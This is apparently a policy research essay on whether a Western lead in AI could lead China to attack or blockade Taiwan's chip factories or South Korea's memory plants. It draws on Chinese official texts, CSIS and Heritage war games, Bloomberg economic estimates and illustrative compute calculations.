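China's National People's Congress, in the *Anti-Secession Law* (2005), told the state to use "non-peaceful means" in any of three situations:

- Supporters of independence cause Taiwan to secede, whatever they call it and however they do it.
- Major incidents occur that would entail secession.
- The possibilities for peaceful unification run out completely.

The cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, decide when to act. They only have to report promptly to the legislature's standing committee.

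The law hardly restricts Beijing because the third condition contains no test for when peaceful unification has become impossible. Leaders who wanted a war for some other reason, such as fear of American AI, could invoke that condition. Beijing has also found new uses for the law. According to CSIS's *Employing “Non-Peaceful” Means Against Taiwan*, the government cited it in June 2024 when it announced 22 articles on criminal punishment for leaders and advocates of Taiwanese independence.

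*The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022), a white paper from China's Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, calls peaceful unification the first choice and force the last resort. It says China would take "drastic measures" only if separatists or foreign powers crossed its red lines, which it does not define. The white paper came out in August, two months before the first broad US chip controls, so it could not have mentioned them. But it also does not mention that Washington had barred Huawei from using TSMC in 2020.

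The white paper's claim that China's growth makes unification steadily more likely matters more for the closing-window argument. The mainland's economy was about seven times the size of Taiwan's in 1980 and more than 22 times its size in 2021. The white paper also lists technological strength, along with economic and military power, as a curb on separatists and their foreign supporters. A leader who believes that time favors China has little reason to hurry. The case for patience would weaken if China's leaders came to think they were falling behind in technology for good.

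The white paper also accuses foreign powers of using Taiwan as a pawn to undermine China's development, and warns that China will not tolerate any infringement of its "sovereignty, security and development interests". Beijing could apply this language to American chip controls that work through Taiwanese companies.

### Xi's warnings to Trump

Xi told Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026 that Taiwan was the most important issue between their two countries and that mishandling it would lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The ministry's account also covers trade, farming, tourism and the war in Ukraine, but not chips or AI. After the visit, Trump paused a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, according to the Associated Press's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

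Xi discussed AI when he visited the White House on 24 September, but Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports those remarks separately from his remarks on Taiwan. He said that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reason to cooperate, and that they should not be "guarding against each other", which was probably a complaint about export controls. On Taiwan, he said he hoped that the United States would continue to oppose independence. *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi* (Madhani, Tang and Price, 2026) reports that Xi wanted Trump to stop arms sales to Taiwan permanently and to loosen the limits on advanced chips.

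The summit between Trump and Xi produced no breakthrough on any major dispute, according to David Sacks (the Asia specialist, not the investor who has advised Trump on AI) in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026). The two sides extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump did not explicitly oppose Taiwan independence. Sacks notes that the Chinese verb translated as "adhere to" is closer to "persist in", which implies that Beijing thinks Trump has already moved towards its position.

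The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington issued new chip export rules. Xi still said that relations had generally been stable and positive, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi was sterner on Taiwan, saying the United States should do the "right thing" if it wanted to avoid major setbacks. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to a Chinese account cited in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The white paper had already acknowledged in 2022 that American officials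 said this.

In these accounts, Xi warns of conflict over Taiwan but treats AI as a subject for talks. He also urged Trump in May and September to avoid the Thucydides Trap, a comparison that casts China as the rising power. The comparison does not suggest panic, though a leader who privately thought his country had begun an irreversible decline could still use it in public.

### Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC

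Some people in China have linked chips to the use of force. In a speech that Chinese media published in June 2022, the economist Chen Wenling said that if the West imposed sanctions on China as destructive as those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan and seize TSMC. Chen also warned that TSMC was speeding up its move to the United States, where it planned six factories, and said that China must not let the transfer succeed. The speech combines an argument for seizing TSMC with an argument that the time to do so is running out. It was published four months before the October 2022 US export controls on chips.

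Chen was chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank under the state planning agency. The post gave Chen some standing in economic policy debates but no authority over the armed forces or Taiwan policy. Censors let the speech circulate, so the government presumably did not consider the idea off-limits. No senior official appears to have endorsed it in public.

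Chen's condition is also far from being met. The sanctions on Russia hit its banks, foreign reserves and much of its trade, and went far beyond the chip controls on China. The most likely reason for the West to impose similar sanctions on China would be an attack on Taiwan, in which case the war would come before the sanctions.

When Chinese officials discuss Taiwan's chips, they tend to treat them as part of the sovereignty dispute, as Beijing's spokesperson did when Taiwan planned tighter export controls in 2026.

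### Would Beijing want Taiwan without its chips?

Hsiao argues in a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the AI race is changing Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. On this view, Beijing would want Taiwan even if the island had never made chips. China's leaders have long considered unification essential to what they call the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", and Xi has tied his legacy to bringing the island under Communist Party rule in his lifetime.

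She is probably right about the motive, and the official texts support her. But that motive has existed since 1949, so it cannot explain the timing of an attack. A Western lead in AI could still affect the timing by changing the military balance or the expected American response.

Hsiao also argues that the proposed rule against using foreign foundries is hard to reconcile with any plan to seize TSMC. The rule is good but not conclusive evidence against seizure being a main motive. It is only a proposal, and a government that hoped to capture TSMC might still want its companies to manage without it, in case the factories did not survive.

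If anything, the proposal makes an attack meant to deny chips to the United States slightly more plausible, because China would have less to lose if a war destroyed TSMC. The United States has more to lose as its AI industry grows, and Hsiao shows that its dependence on Taiwan extends beyond Nvidia. AMD's Helios system relies on several Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI has turned to TSMC to make its first chip, Jalapeño.

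This complicates Hsiao's advice that Washington should cite its dependence on Taiwan to argue for stability, both at home and with Beijing. The argument is straightforward at home, but an official in Beijing who wanted to slow American AI could see the same dependence as a reason to attack. Chinese planners surely know most of these facts already, so repeating them would do little harm, but it might not help much either.

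Beijing's political aims are a better argument than the foundry rule against the idea that China would destroy TSMC to deny others its chips. The white paper promises to protect private property in Taiwan after unification and to spend more of the island's revenue on living standards. The Anti-Secession Law requires the state to minimise losses to Taiwanese civilians and foreigners if it uses force. Neither commitment would reliably restrain an army at war, but both suggest that Beijing hopes to govern the island, and wrecking its largest company would make that harder. Chen also wanted China to take TSMC rather than destroy it. The case for destroying it comes mostly from American writers such as Thompson, who are guessing what China would do.

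### Does Beijing expect AGI?

The denial argument also depends on Chinese leaders believing that American AI could become decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, judging by its public statements and actions. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" have constructed almost all of the story that China is in such a race. It also finds less secrecy and fewer technology controls around AI than in the nuclear arms race. China's October 2026 draft rules on AI exports are a small step towards such controls.

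Official policy puts more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI first. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for AI development geared to applications and for self-reliance in advanced chips. The cabinet's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A country with these goals can do well with models a few months behind the best, but it still needs a great deal of compute to run them for hundreds of millions of people. A chip shortage would therefore hurt, though it would look more like slower growth than final defeat.

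Some Chinese companies are much more ambitious. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has made AGI his company's goal, and he attended a meeting between Xi and business leaders in February 2025. Xi has therefore had the chance to hear the case for AGI from people who believe it, but the length of time Beijing held back imports of the H200 raises doubt about whether he accepts it.

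Xi's remarks are ambiguous. In Washington he said that competition should be a "race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. The Associated Press took this as a challenge to Trump's claim that the front-runner in AI automatically wins. If Xi meant it, he does not regard an American lead as permanent. But China has far fewer chips, so he has an obvious interest in saying that nobody can win. He also called for keeping AI under human control, which shows some concern about its risks but not how soon he expects it to become dangerous.

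*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American view of AI as a race takes hold. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that the United States should race ahead and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. The paper objects that his plan seems to assume China would not start a preventive war first. Chinese officials can read these statements and proposals, but they can also see Washington licensing H200 sales, which the paper treats as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

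Events would probably persuade Chinese leaders more than slogans would. The clearest would be an American AI system that plainly changed how wars are fought, or a lead in models that grew from months to years. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017, is a mild precedent. Two months after the match, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials must have started drafting it before the match, but AlphaGo's victories helped to convince many people in China that the technology mattered. The government responded by investing, which was natural because it believed it could catch up.

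### What public statements can reveal

Xi may well have raised chips with Trump in terms that neither government published, since official accounts of meetings leave things out. Hsiao writes that the United States and China agreed in May 2026 on the importance of AI safety measures, but the Chinese ministry's account of the main talks that month does not mention AI. After the September visit, Sacks at the Council on Foreign Relations found that Washington announced Chinese coal purchases and a joint investment board that the Chinese account omitted. According to the American account, the two leaders had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", a term China has not adopted.

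The lack of any mention of chips in official texts reveals little about whether China plans to attack chip factories, because a surprise attack would require secrecy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has such a plan, and expects official texts to leave out chips 99 percent of the time if it does and 95 percent of the time if it does not. Finding no mention of chips should leave the estimate at just over 10 percent.

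Threatening force to make Washington drop its chip controls differs from a secret plan to attack, because a threat works only if Washington hears it. Beijing could threaten privately, so assume that its public statements would still leave out chips 30 percent of the time if it were making such threats. An initial estimate of 10 percent that it is making them would then fall to about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but China's public statements are fairly good evidence that it is not using the threat of war to bargain over chips, and very weak evidence about any secret plan to destroy them.

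Records of private discussions would be much more useful than public statements, but they usually emerge long afterwards. Historians know how oil forecasts affected Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 because they can read what its leaders told each other. No comparable records of Xi's discussions of AI are available. Speeches by think-tank economists are a poor substitute because outsiders cannot tell whether the speaker is repeating officials' views, trying to influence officials or seeking attention.

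China has sometimes acted on its warnings. In October 1950 Zhou Enlai, the premier, told India's ambassador that China would intervene in Korea if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American officials largely dismissed the message, and China entered the war that month. If China ever named chip controls as a red line over Taiwan, the United States would have reason to take the warning seriously, though it might be a bluff.

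## War games and models of an attack on Taiwan

An attack on Taiwan could help China in the AI race if China captured the chip factories and ran them, or if it stopped the United States from getting their chips. Capture is very unlikely to work. Cutting off the supply would slow American AI sharply, but the United States would probably still have several times as much compute as China two years later. War games and economic models suggest that China would suffer very heavy losses either way.

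### Why a captured factory would stop

Pham and Scholten point out that a captured TSMC would still need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply the machines that lay down microscopically thin layers and find defects a few nanometres wide. CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Washington could forbid these companies to support an occupied TSMC. The factories would then be unable to maintain their existing equipment.

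China would also need TSMC's staff. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in August 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, expect some workers to refuse to work for a Beijing-controlled company and others to quietly sabotage equipment. The work is so exacting that even a small loss of effort could ruin output. Many Taiwanese executives are American citizens or have children who are, and they have seen prominent Chinese businesspeople disappear. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that much of TSMC's edge reportedly depends on what a small number of people know.

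Taiwan's chip factories might not survive an invasion. Bloomberg Economics (2026) points out that many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its economic hubs, so even precise missiles could damage the factories. A captured factory with good stocks of chemicals and spare parts might run for a while, and Chinese engineers could learn something from its machines, but these would be small gains from a war.

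### The threat to destroy TSMC

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) argue that the United States can no longer count on defeating an invasion of Taiwan, so it should help make Taiwan not worth seizing. Taiwan would prepare to destroy TSMC's facilities, perhaps with a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically, and the United States would plan to evacuate the engineers. Sweden similarly threatened to destroy its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip factories on the mainland.

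The threat relies on punishing China, whose own factories made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. China now makes more of its own chips, so the punishment would hurt less. McKinney and Harris accept that no single penalty would deter Beijing, so they combine the threat with sanctions, preparations for guerrilla war and a clear statement from the United States that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

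Some people in Washington support destroying TSMC if China tries to capture it. Elbridge Colby, whom Trump nominated as the Pentagon's policy chief, has said this would be imperative, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, compared it to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940.

The CFR article makes three objections. China would want Taiwan just as much if the island were poor and agrarian, so the prospect of losing TSMC would not deter it. Talk of blowing up Taiwan's most admired company also helps Chinese propaganda: in March 2023, China's foreign minister asked why Washington was secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". And an embargo would stop the factories without explosives. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*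 also argues for an embargo instead, partly because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles.

The critics are more convincing here, because an embargo would achieve most of what demolition would, and Washington could lift it if Taiwan won. Their first objection is weaker, since Beijing could want Taiwan for political reasons and still consider the economic damage when deciding when to attack.

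### A takeover without an invasion

Collins and Erickson describe how China might acquire TSMC in working order. In their scenario, China begins live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027. It makes ships and aircraft stop in China for inspection, but promises to let TSMC's supplies and exports through. Insurers become alarmed, food and fuel run low, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. In August, Chinese state investors offer to buy 51 percent of the company. If TSMC and Taipei accept, China will guarantee safe passage to the island. If they refuse, the exercises may continue for months.

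The stake would cost about $153 billion at that price, far less than a war. Collins and Erickson consider the scenario unlikely but worth preparing for. They suggest that Taiwan's government hold a "golden share" that lets it veto any takeover, as Britain's does in Rolls-Royce, and that American authorities invalidate share sales made under military pressure. When Collins and Erickson wrote, American investors held 41 percent of TSMC's Taiwan-listed shares.

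This scenario weakens the case for relying on an embargo. After an invasion, the United States would probably have lost Taiwan's chips already, so it would give up little by cutting off the factories. But after a coerced sale, TSMC might still be shipping processors to Nvidia and Apple. Collins and Erickson think many American companies and allied governments would then oppose an embargo because it would hurt them economically. They note that Washington had avoided serious sanctions on Russian oil for the same reason, and that TSMC matters several times more.

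China would still have to keep the engineers working, and Taiwan's government would have to agree to a sale that most of its voters would presumably oppose. If Beijing could pressure Taiwan into selling, it might prefer to ask for political concessions instead of shares.

### How much compute an attack would deny

If China mainly wants to deprive the United States of chips, it doesn't need the factories to survive. The effect of losing them depends on how much compute each side already has and how much it adds each year.

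In an illustrative example, the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. In peacetime they add 100 and 8 a year, so after two years the United States has 11.5 times as much as China. If the loss of Taiwan's output cuts those additions to 10 and 4, the United States has only 6.7 times as much after two years. China has narrowed the ratio but is still far behind, and to catch up it would have to add more each year than the United States does. If China somehow added 20 a year after the attack while the United States added 10, it would catch up in nine years. If a tenth of all chips also wore out each year, it would take only about six, because the side with more compute would lose more to wear.

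Published estimates can replace most of these numbers, although two of the inputs are still guesses.

- **Starting stock.** You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, puts the world total at around 20 million H100 equivalents, a little above the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Applying Epoch AI's shares of 72 and 10 percent gives the United States 14.4 million and China 2 million.
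- **Peacetime growth.** Chip sales, measured in computing power, have been growing about 2.5 times a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate, it would reach 50 million after one year and 125 million after two. Both countries keep their shares.
- **China after an attack.** Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Nvidia accounts for somewhat over 60 percent of the world's compute. That suggests about 0.7 million a year from Huawei. Other Chinese companies would add some, but Huawei would also struggle to get foreign memory.
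- **The United States after an attack.** Nobody seems to know how many AI chips the world could make without Taiwan. One version assumes that the United States keeps 10 percent of its planned first-year additions. Another assumes 38 percent, because Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan has 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. The higher figure is optimistic, since Taiwan's share of AI chips is much larger than that.

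| After two years | United States (millions of H100 equivalents) | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 90.0 | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| Attack, US keeps 10 percent of additions | 18.7 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| The same, with 10 percent of chips wearing out each year | 15.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Attack, US keeps 38 percent of additions | 30.8 | 3.4 | 9.0 |

In the last row, the attack worsens China's relative position because China would also lose the TSMC-made chips that it imports or smuggles. With these figures, an attack narrows the ratio only if the United States keeps less than about a quarter of its planned additions. Even if the United States keeps only a tenth, China has about 73 percent less compute than it would have had in peace, while the United States has 79 percent less.

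Delaying American AI is a better reason for China to attack than catching up with it. If Chinese leaders feared an AI system that required a certain amount of compute, they might not care much about the ratio. In the second row of the table, the United States takes two years to reach a level of compute that it would have passed in less than four months without a war. A leader who expected American AI to become decisive in 2029 might find that delay attractive.

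The delay to the most advanced American AI would probably be shorter than the figures suggest. The leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to You's article. After an attack, the American government could move existing chips from advertising or video recommendations to the most important projects, so their compute could keep growing for some time even if total supply barely grew.

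The United States might also take a larger share of whatever chips were left. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard 2026) describes an exercise in which European officials played out a crisis that cut Taiwan's chip exports by half. The Europeans were confident they could cope until the delegates for Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all of the remaining chips. If that happened with AI chips, halving the supply would reduce the American share from 72 percent to 50 percent of the original total, a loss of less than a third.

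Waiting might do as much for China's relative position as attacking would. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of compute, measured by the electricity it uses, will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. Its other assumptions leave the United States with 69 percent, 4.6 times China's share. A Chinese planner who believed this forecast would have little reason to attack. However, measuring electricity overstates China's share because its chips do less computing per watt, and Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is much more pessimistic.

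### What the war games found

CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* is the best-known study of an invasion. CSIS set its war game in 2026 and ran it 24 times. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games lasted three to four weeks, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. The rules for deciding battles drew partly on comparisons with past military operations.

In most of CSIS's war games, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion. Taiwan remained autonomous, but its economy was devastated. CSIS put American and allied losses at tens of thousands of service members, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. EurAsian Times' *10,000 PLA Troops Killed, 150 Fighter Jets Shot Down* reports that the results included at least two sunk American aircraft carriers and about 10,000 dead Chinese troops. China's military has improved since CSIS designed the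 game, so its chances may be better now.

Chinese officers may also picture a much shorter war. An analyst with connections in the Chinese navy told McKinney and Harris that the military's goal was to succeed within 14 hours, because it expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. If Xi believed China could win before the United States and Japan responded, the CSIS results would not deter him.

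*Lights Out?* (Cancian et al., 2025) used 26 games to study a blockade of Taiwan in 2028. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) explains how they worked. In 19 games the designers fixed how far each side would escalate, from coast guard boardings up to attacks on American bases in Japan and on the Chinese mainland. In five others the players chose how far to escalate. Each week, for up to 20 weeks, a model calculated which merchant ships were available, which ones reached Taiwan and how much electricity the island could produce, and the players then made new decisions.

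With no imports, Taiwan would run out of coal in the ninth week. Its electricity production would fall to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services, so the chip factories would have stopped by then.

In one of the games, Chinese forces attacked ships offshore while the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys from Japan. Taiwan's electricity fell to 35 percent of normal before the convoys restored it. By then Taiwan and the United States had lost more than a hundred merchant ships. Each side had lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and there were thousands of casualties overall. A blockade could therefore interrupt Taiwan's chip production for weeks even if it failed to make Taiwan surrender.

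CSIS concluded that a blockade would expose China to significant losses and risks. Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) reports that players on both sides were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway, although some of the free-play games ended with a way out that limited the violence.

*Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes a single game about nuclear escalation that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, held in October 2025 with 15 players. The game began three weeks into an invasion in 2030, with 20,000 Chinese troops ashore near Taichung. Some American stocks of munitions and fuel were already below 40 percent of what the forces needed.

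China did much better here than in most of the CSIS games. It broke out of its beachhead and hardened the airfields it had captured. In the fourth and last turn, with precision weapons and jet fuel nearly gone, the American team used nuclear weapons against Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland. The Chinese team had used none because its players thought that they were winning and that time favored them. They said afterwards that they would have kept fighting and would have considered nuclear strikes on air bases in the continental United States.

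One game can't show how likely nuclear war would be, and Heritage designed this one to include nuclear escalation. But it suggests that a conventional Chinese victory might lead the United States to use nuclear weapons, so a successful invasion could be more dangerous for China than a stalemate. A Chinese planner could easily miss this danger. In the survey after the game, three-quarters of responses were that both sides could keep nuclear use within the region, but a Chinese leader could not count on that.

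All of these games begin after Beijing has decided to use force. CSIS's blockade scenario doesn't specify Xi's reason, which could be long-held plans, pressure at home or a provocation by Taiwan. The games are therefore evidence about the losses an attack would cause, but not about whether a Western lead in AI would provoke one.

### Economic damage

Bloomberg Economics published its main estimates in February 2026 and some revised ones by June. The table gives the percentage fall in gross domestic product (GDP) in the first year. The June figures for China and the United States are approximate because Leonard says only that Germany's loss would be roughly twice theirs.

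| | War (February estimate) | War (June estimate) | Blockade (February estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40 | – | 12.5 |
| South Korea | 23 | – | – |
| Japan | 14.7 | – | – |
| China | 11 | about 7 | 8.9 |
| European Union | 10.9 | – | – |
| Germany | – | 14 | – |
| India | 8 | – | – |
| United States | 6.6 | about 7 | 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | 6.1 | – | – |
| World | 9.6 | over 8 | 5.3 |

The February estimate of the worldwide cost of a war is $10.6 trillion. It assumes that trade between the United States and China stops completely, that American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, and that shipping through East Asian ports is severely disrupted. For simplicity, it also assumes that the war lasts a year, though Bloomberg Economics thinks a few months is plausible. The figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars.

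The estimates could be too low because they leave out nuclear weapons, strikes on either side's homeland and a Chinese ban on mineral exports. If every industry that depends on chips stopped entirely, the world would lose more than 15 percent of its GDP. Stockpiles of chips and materials would reduce the damage.

The models give some support to the idea that China would suffer less than other countries from the chip shortage itself. In the February war scenario, China stops exporting its own older types of chips. Outside China, production of advanced electronics falls by 75 percent and production of other goods that need chips falls by 65 percent, while Chinese manufacturers face a shortfall of only 30 percent. China's GDP still falls further than America's, because China loses so much trade.

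A blockade looks particularly bad for China, whose loss would be nearly three times America's as a share of GDP. Epoch AI, using a different method, similarly estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China also depends on the waters it would be fighting in, since about 58 percent of its seaborne imports passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to a CSIS report described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026).

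The June revision weakens this point in the case of a war, because its estimates of Chinese and American losses are about equal. China would still not gain an economic advantage. A leader who attacked to slow American AI would have to care much more about AI than about the rest of the economy.

American losses might also be larger than the models show, because the stock market and business investment depend heavily on AI. If the loss of Taiwan's chips caused a crash, American companies might cancel data centres they could otherwise have filled with chips later.

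### Quarantine, blockade or missiles

China could interrupt the supply of chips without landing troops, and its options differ in how long the interruption would last.

| Means | How it stops chips | Time to recover | Main drawback for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Inspectors delay fuel, chemicals or finished chips | Weeks, if the factories keep running | Easy to relax, and the United States may take most of what gets out |
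| Blockade | Factories run short of power and materials | Months, if they have stood idle | Great harm to Chinese trade, and pressure to escalate |
| Strikes on the power system | Factories lose electricity | Weeks to years, depending on the damage | Probable war |
| Strikes on chip factories | The machines are wrecked | Years | Probable war, and the loss of the factories to China |

A quarantine is China's least dangerous option and the easiest to defend legally. At the CSIS launch panel, retired admiral Scott Swift said China could justify one by accusing Taiwan of breaking Chinese law, and he mentioned chip production and exports as possible grounds. Taiwan's planned prosecutions of chip smugglers could give China such an excuse.

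Energy is Taiwan's weakest point. It gets nearly half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas and can store only about ten days' supply, according to FDD (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Two writers from the think tank warn that even an "energy quarantine" could halve power generation within weeks. Taiwan's leaders would then have to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers, Fox News reported.

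A short interruption to Taiwan's chip production would do little to change the AI race. If a quarantine or blockade stopped production for five months and the factories took a few more months to recover, American companies would get their chips less than a year late. They would also have a much stronger reason to build factories elsewhere. Cutting off the supply of chips works best if it lasts for years, but the methods that could do that are the most likely to start a war with the United States.

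Attacks on power stations and gas terminals could stop every chip factory on the island at once while leaving the machines mostly intact, so China might still hope to use them later. CSIS found in its war games that Taiwan would have great difficulty maintaining its electricity supply if China bombed the grid. Ukraine has coped with similar Russian attacks, but it can receive supplies across its land borders.

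### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

AI infrastructure has already come under military attack. On 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it, Amazon said in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery services in the region. The Uptime Institute, which tracks data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

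Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. No outside observer has established whether the strikes affected that work.

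Attackers can disable a data centre without destroying its computers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a data centre fully offline. He expects more attacks of this kind as AI becomes more important, including outside the Middle East.

The strikes make it harder to argue that governments would treat commercial computing as off-limits. But they are weak evidence that China would start a war over AI, because Iran was already under attack and was apparently trying to hurt its enemies' operations, not slow their AI progress. In that respect the strikes resemble most past attacks on nuclear facilities.

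The Gulf sites were also much easier to hit than most American compute. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee, and China could not bomb it without attacking the American homeland. If China ever decided to use force against American AI, Taiwan's chip factories would be a more tempting target.

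## South Korea: memory chips, coercion and the routes to war

South Korean companies make most of the memory used in AI chips, so a government that wanted to slow American AI could attack their factories instead of Taiwan's. But China does not claim South Korea, and attacking it would probably mean immediate war with the United States. China has punished South Korea economically before and could easily do so again. If China ever fired missiles at South Korea, it would most likely be because of a war that began over Taiwan.

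### Why AI chips need Korean memory

An AI processor can calculate only as fast as numbers reach it from memory. If a model has to read 100 gigabytes of parameters to produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second can give a single user at most 40 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) raises that limit by linking each stack of memory chips to the processor through a thousand or more connections.

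Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares, which do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding:

| | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 64% | 50% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 15% | 33% |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 18% |

SK Hynix has lost market share in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Samsung has gained more than SK Hynix lost, so South Korea's combined share rose from 79 to 83 percent. Micron makes much of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, which are also within range of Chinese missiles.

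The US has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence for memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold, and a current HBM3E stack reaches about 10. The rule also covers memory that Korean companies make in South Korea with American technology. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the US refuses such licences by default, and Huawei had been getting most of its HBM from Samsung.

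The rule does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, because separate limits on AI chips cover those products. China therefore gets some HBM with every H200 that Washington licenses for sale there.

China's own HBM is not yet a good substitute for foreign HBM. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays a Reuters report that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to begin limited HBM3E production by the end of 2026 even though only 20 to 30 percent of its chips work. At SK Hynix, about 70 percent work. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation. Chinese AI chipmakers have bought foreign HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price, and in September Huawei and three others raised their own prices by 20 to 50 percent. Huawei also sells chips with Huawei-branded HBM but has not said who makes the memory,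 according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*.

### Would destroying the memory factories slow American AI?

If China destroyed South Korea's HBM production and left Taiwan alone, the world could make only about a fifth as many AI chips as before once stocks ran out. In theory, this makes more sense than bombing TSMC as a way to deny America AI chips, because it would hurt American AI about as much as losing most of Taiwan's output, without wrecking an island China wants to govern.

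Attacking South Korea as well as Taiwan would reduce AI chip output little more than attacking Taiwan alone, because output is limited by whichever is scarcer, logic chips or memory. If a war over Taiwan had already cut the supply of logic chips to 10 percent of normal, China could destroy half of the world's HBM production without reducing the number of AI chips further. Korean memory would matter again only once the United States had rebuilt its supply of logic chips elsewhere.

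Moving chip factories to Arizona could make South Korea a more attractive target. If America no longer needed Taiwan for logic chips, Korean memory would be the most concentrated part of the supply chain within easy reach of China. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana, but AMRO, an intergovernmental body that monitors East Asian economies, describes it as a packaging facility in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), so the memory chips would presumably still come from Korea. Someone who accepts the closing-window argument about Taiwan should also want new high-bandwidth memory factories outside Korea.

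### Why a direct attack is unlikely

China has no territorial claim to South Korea, so it lacks the strongest motive it has for attacking Taiwan. China did fight in Korea in 1950, but its aim was to push American-led forces back from its border, not to take territory or industry.

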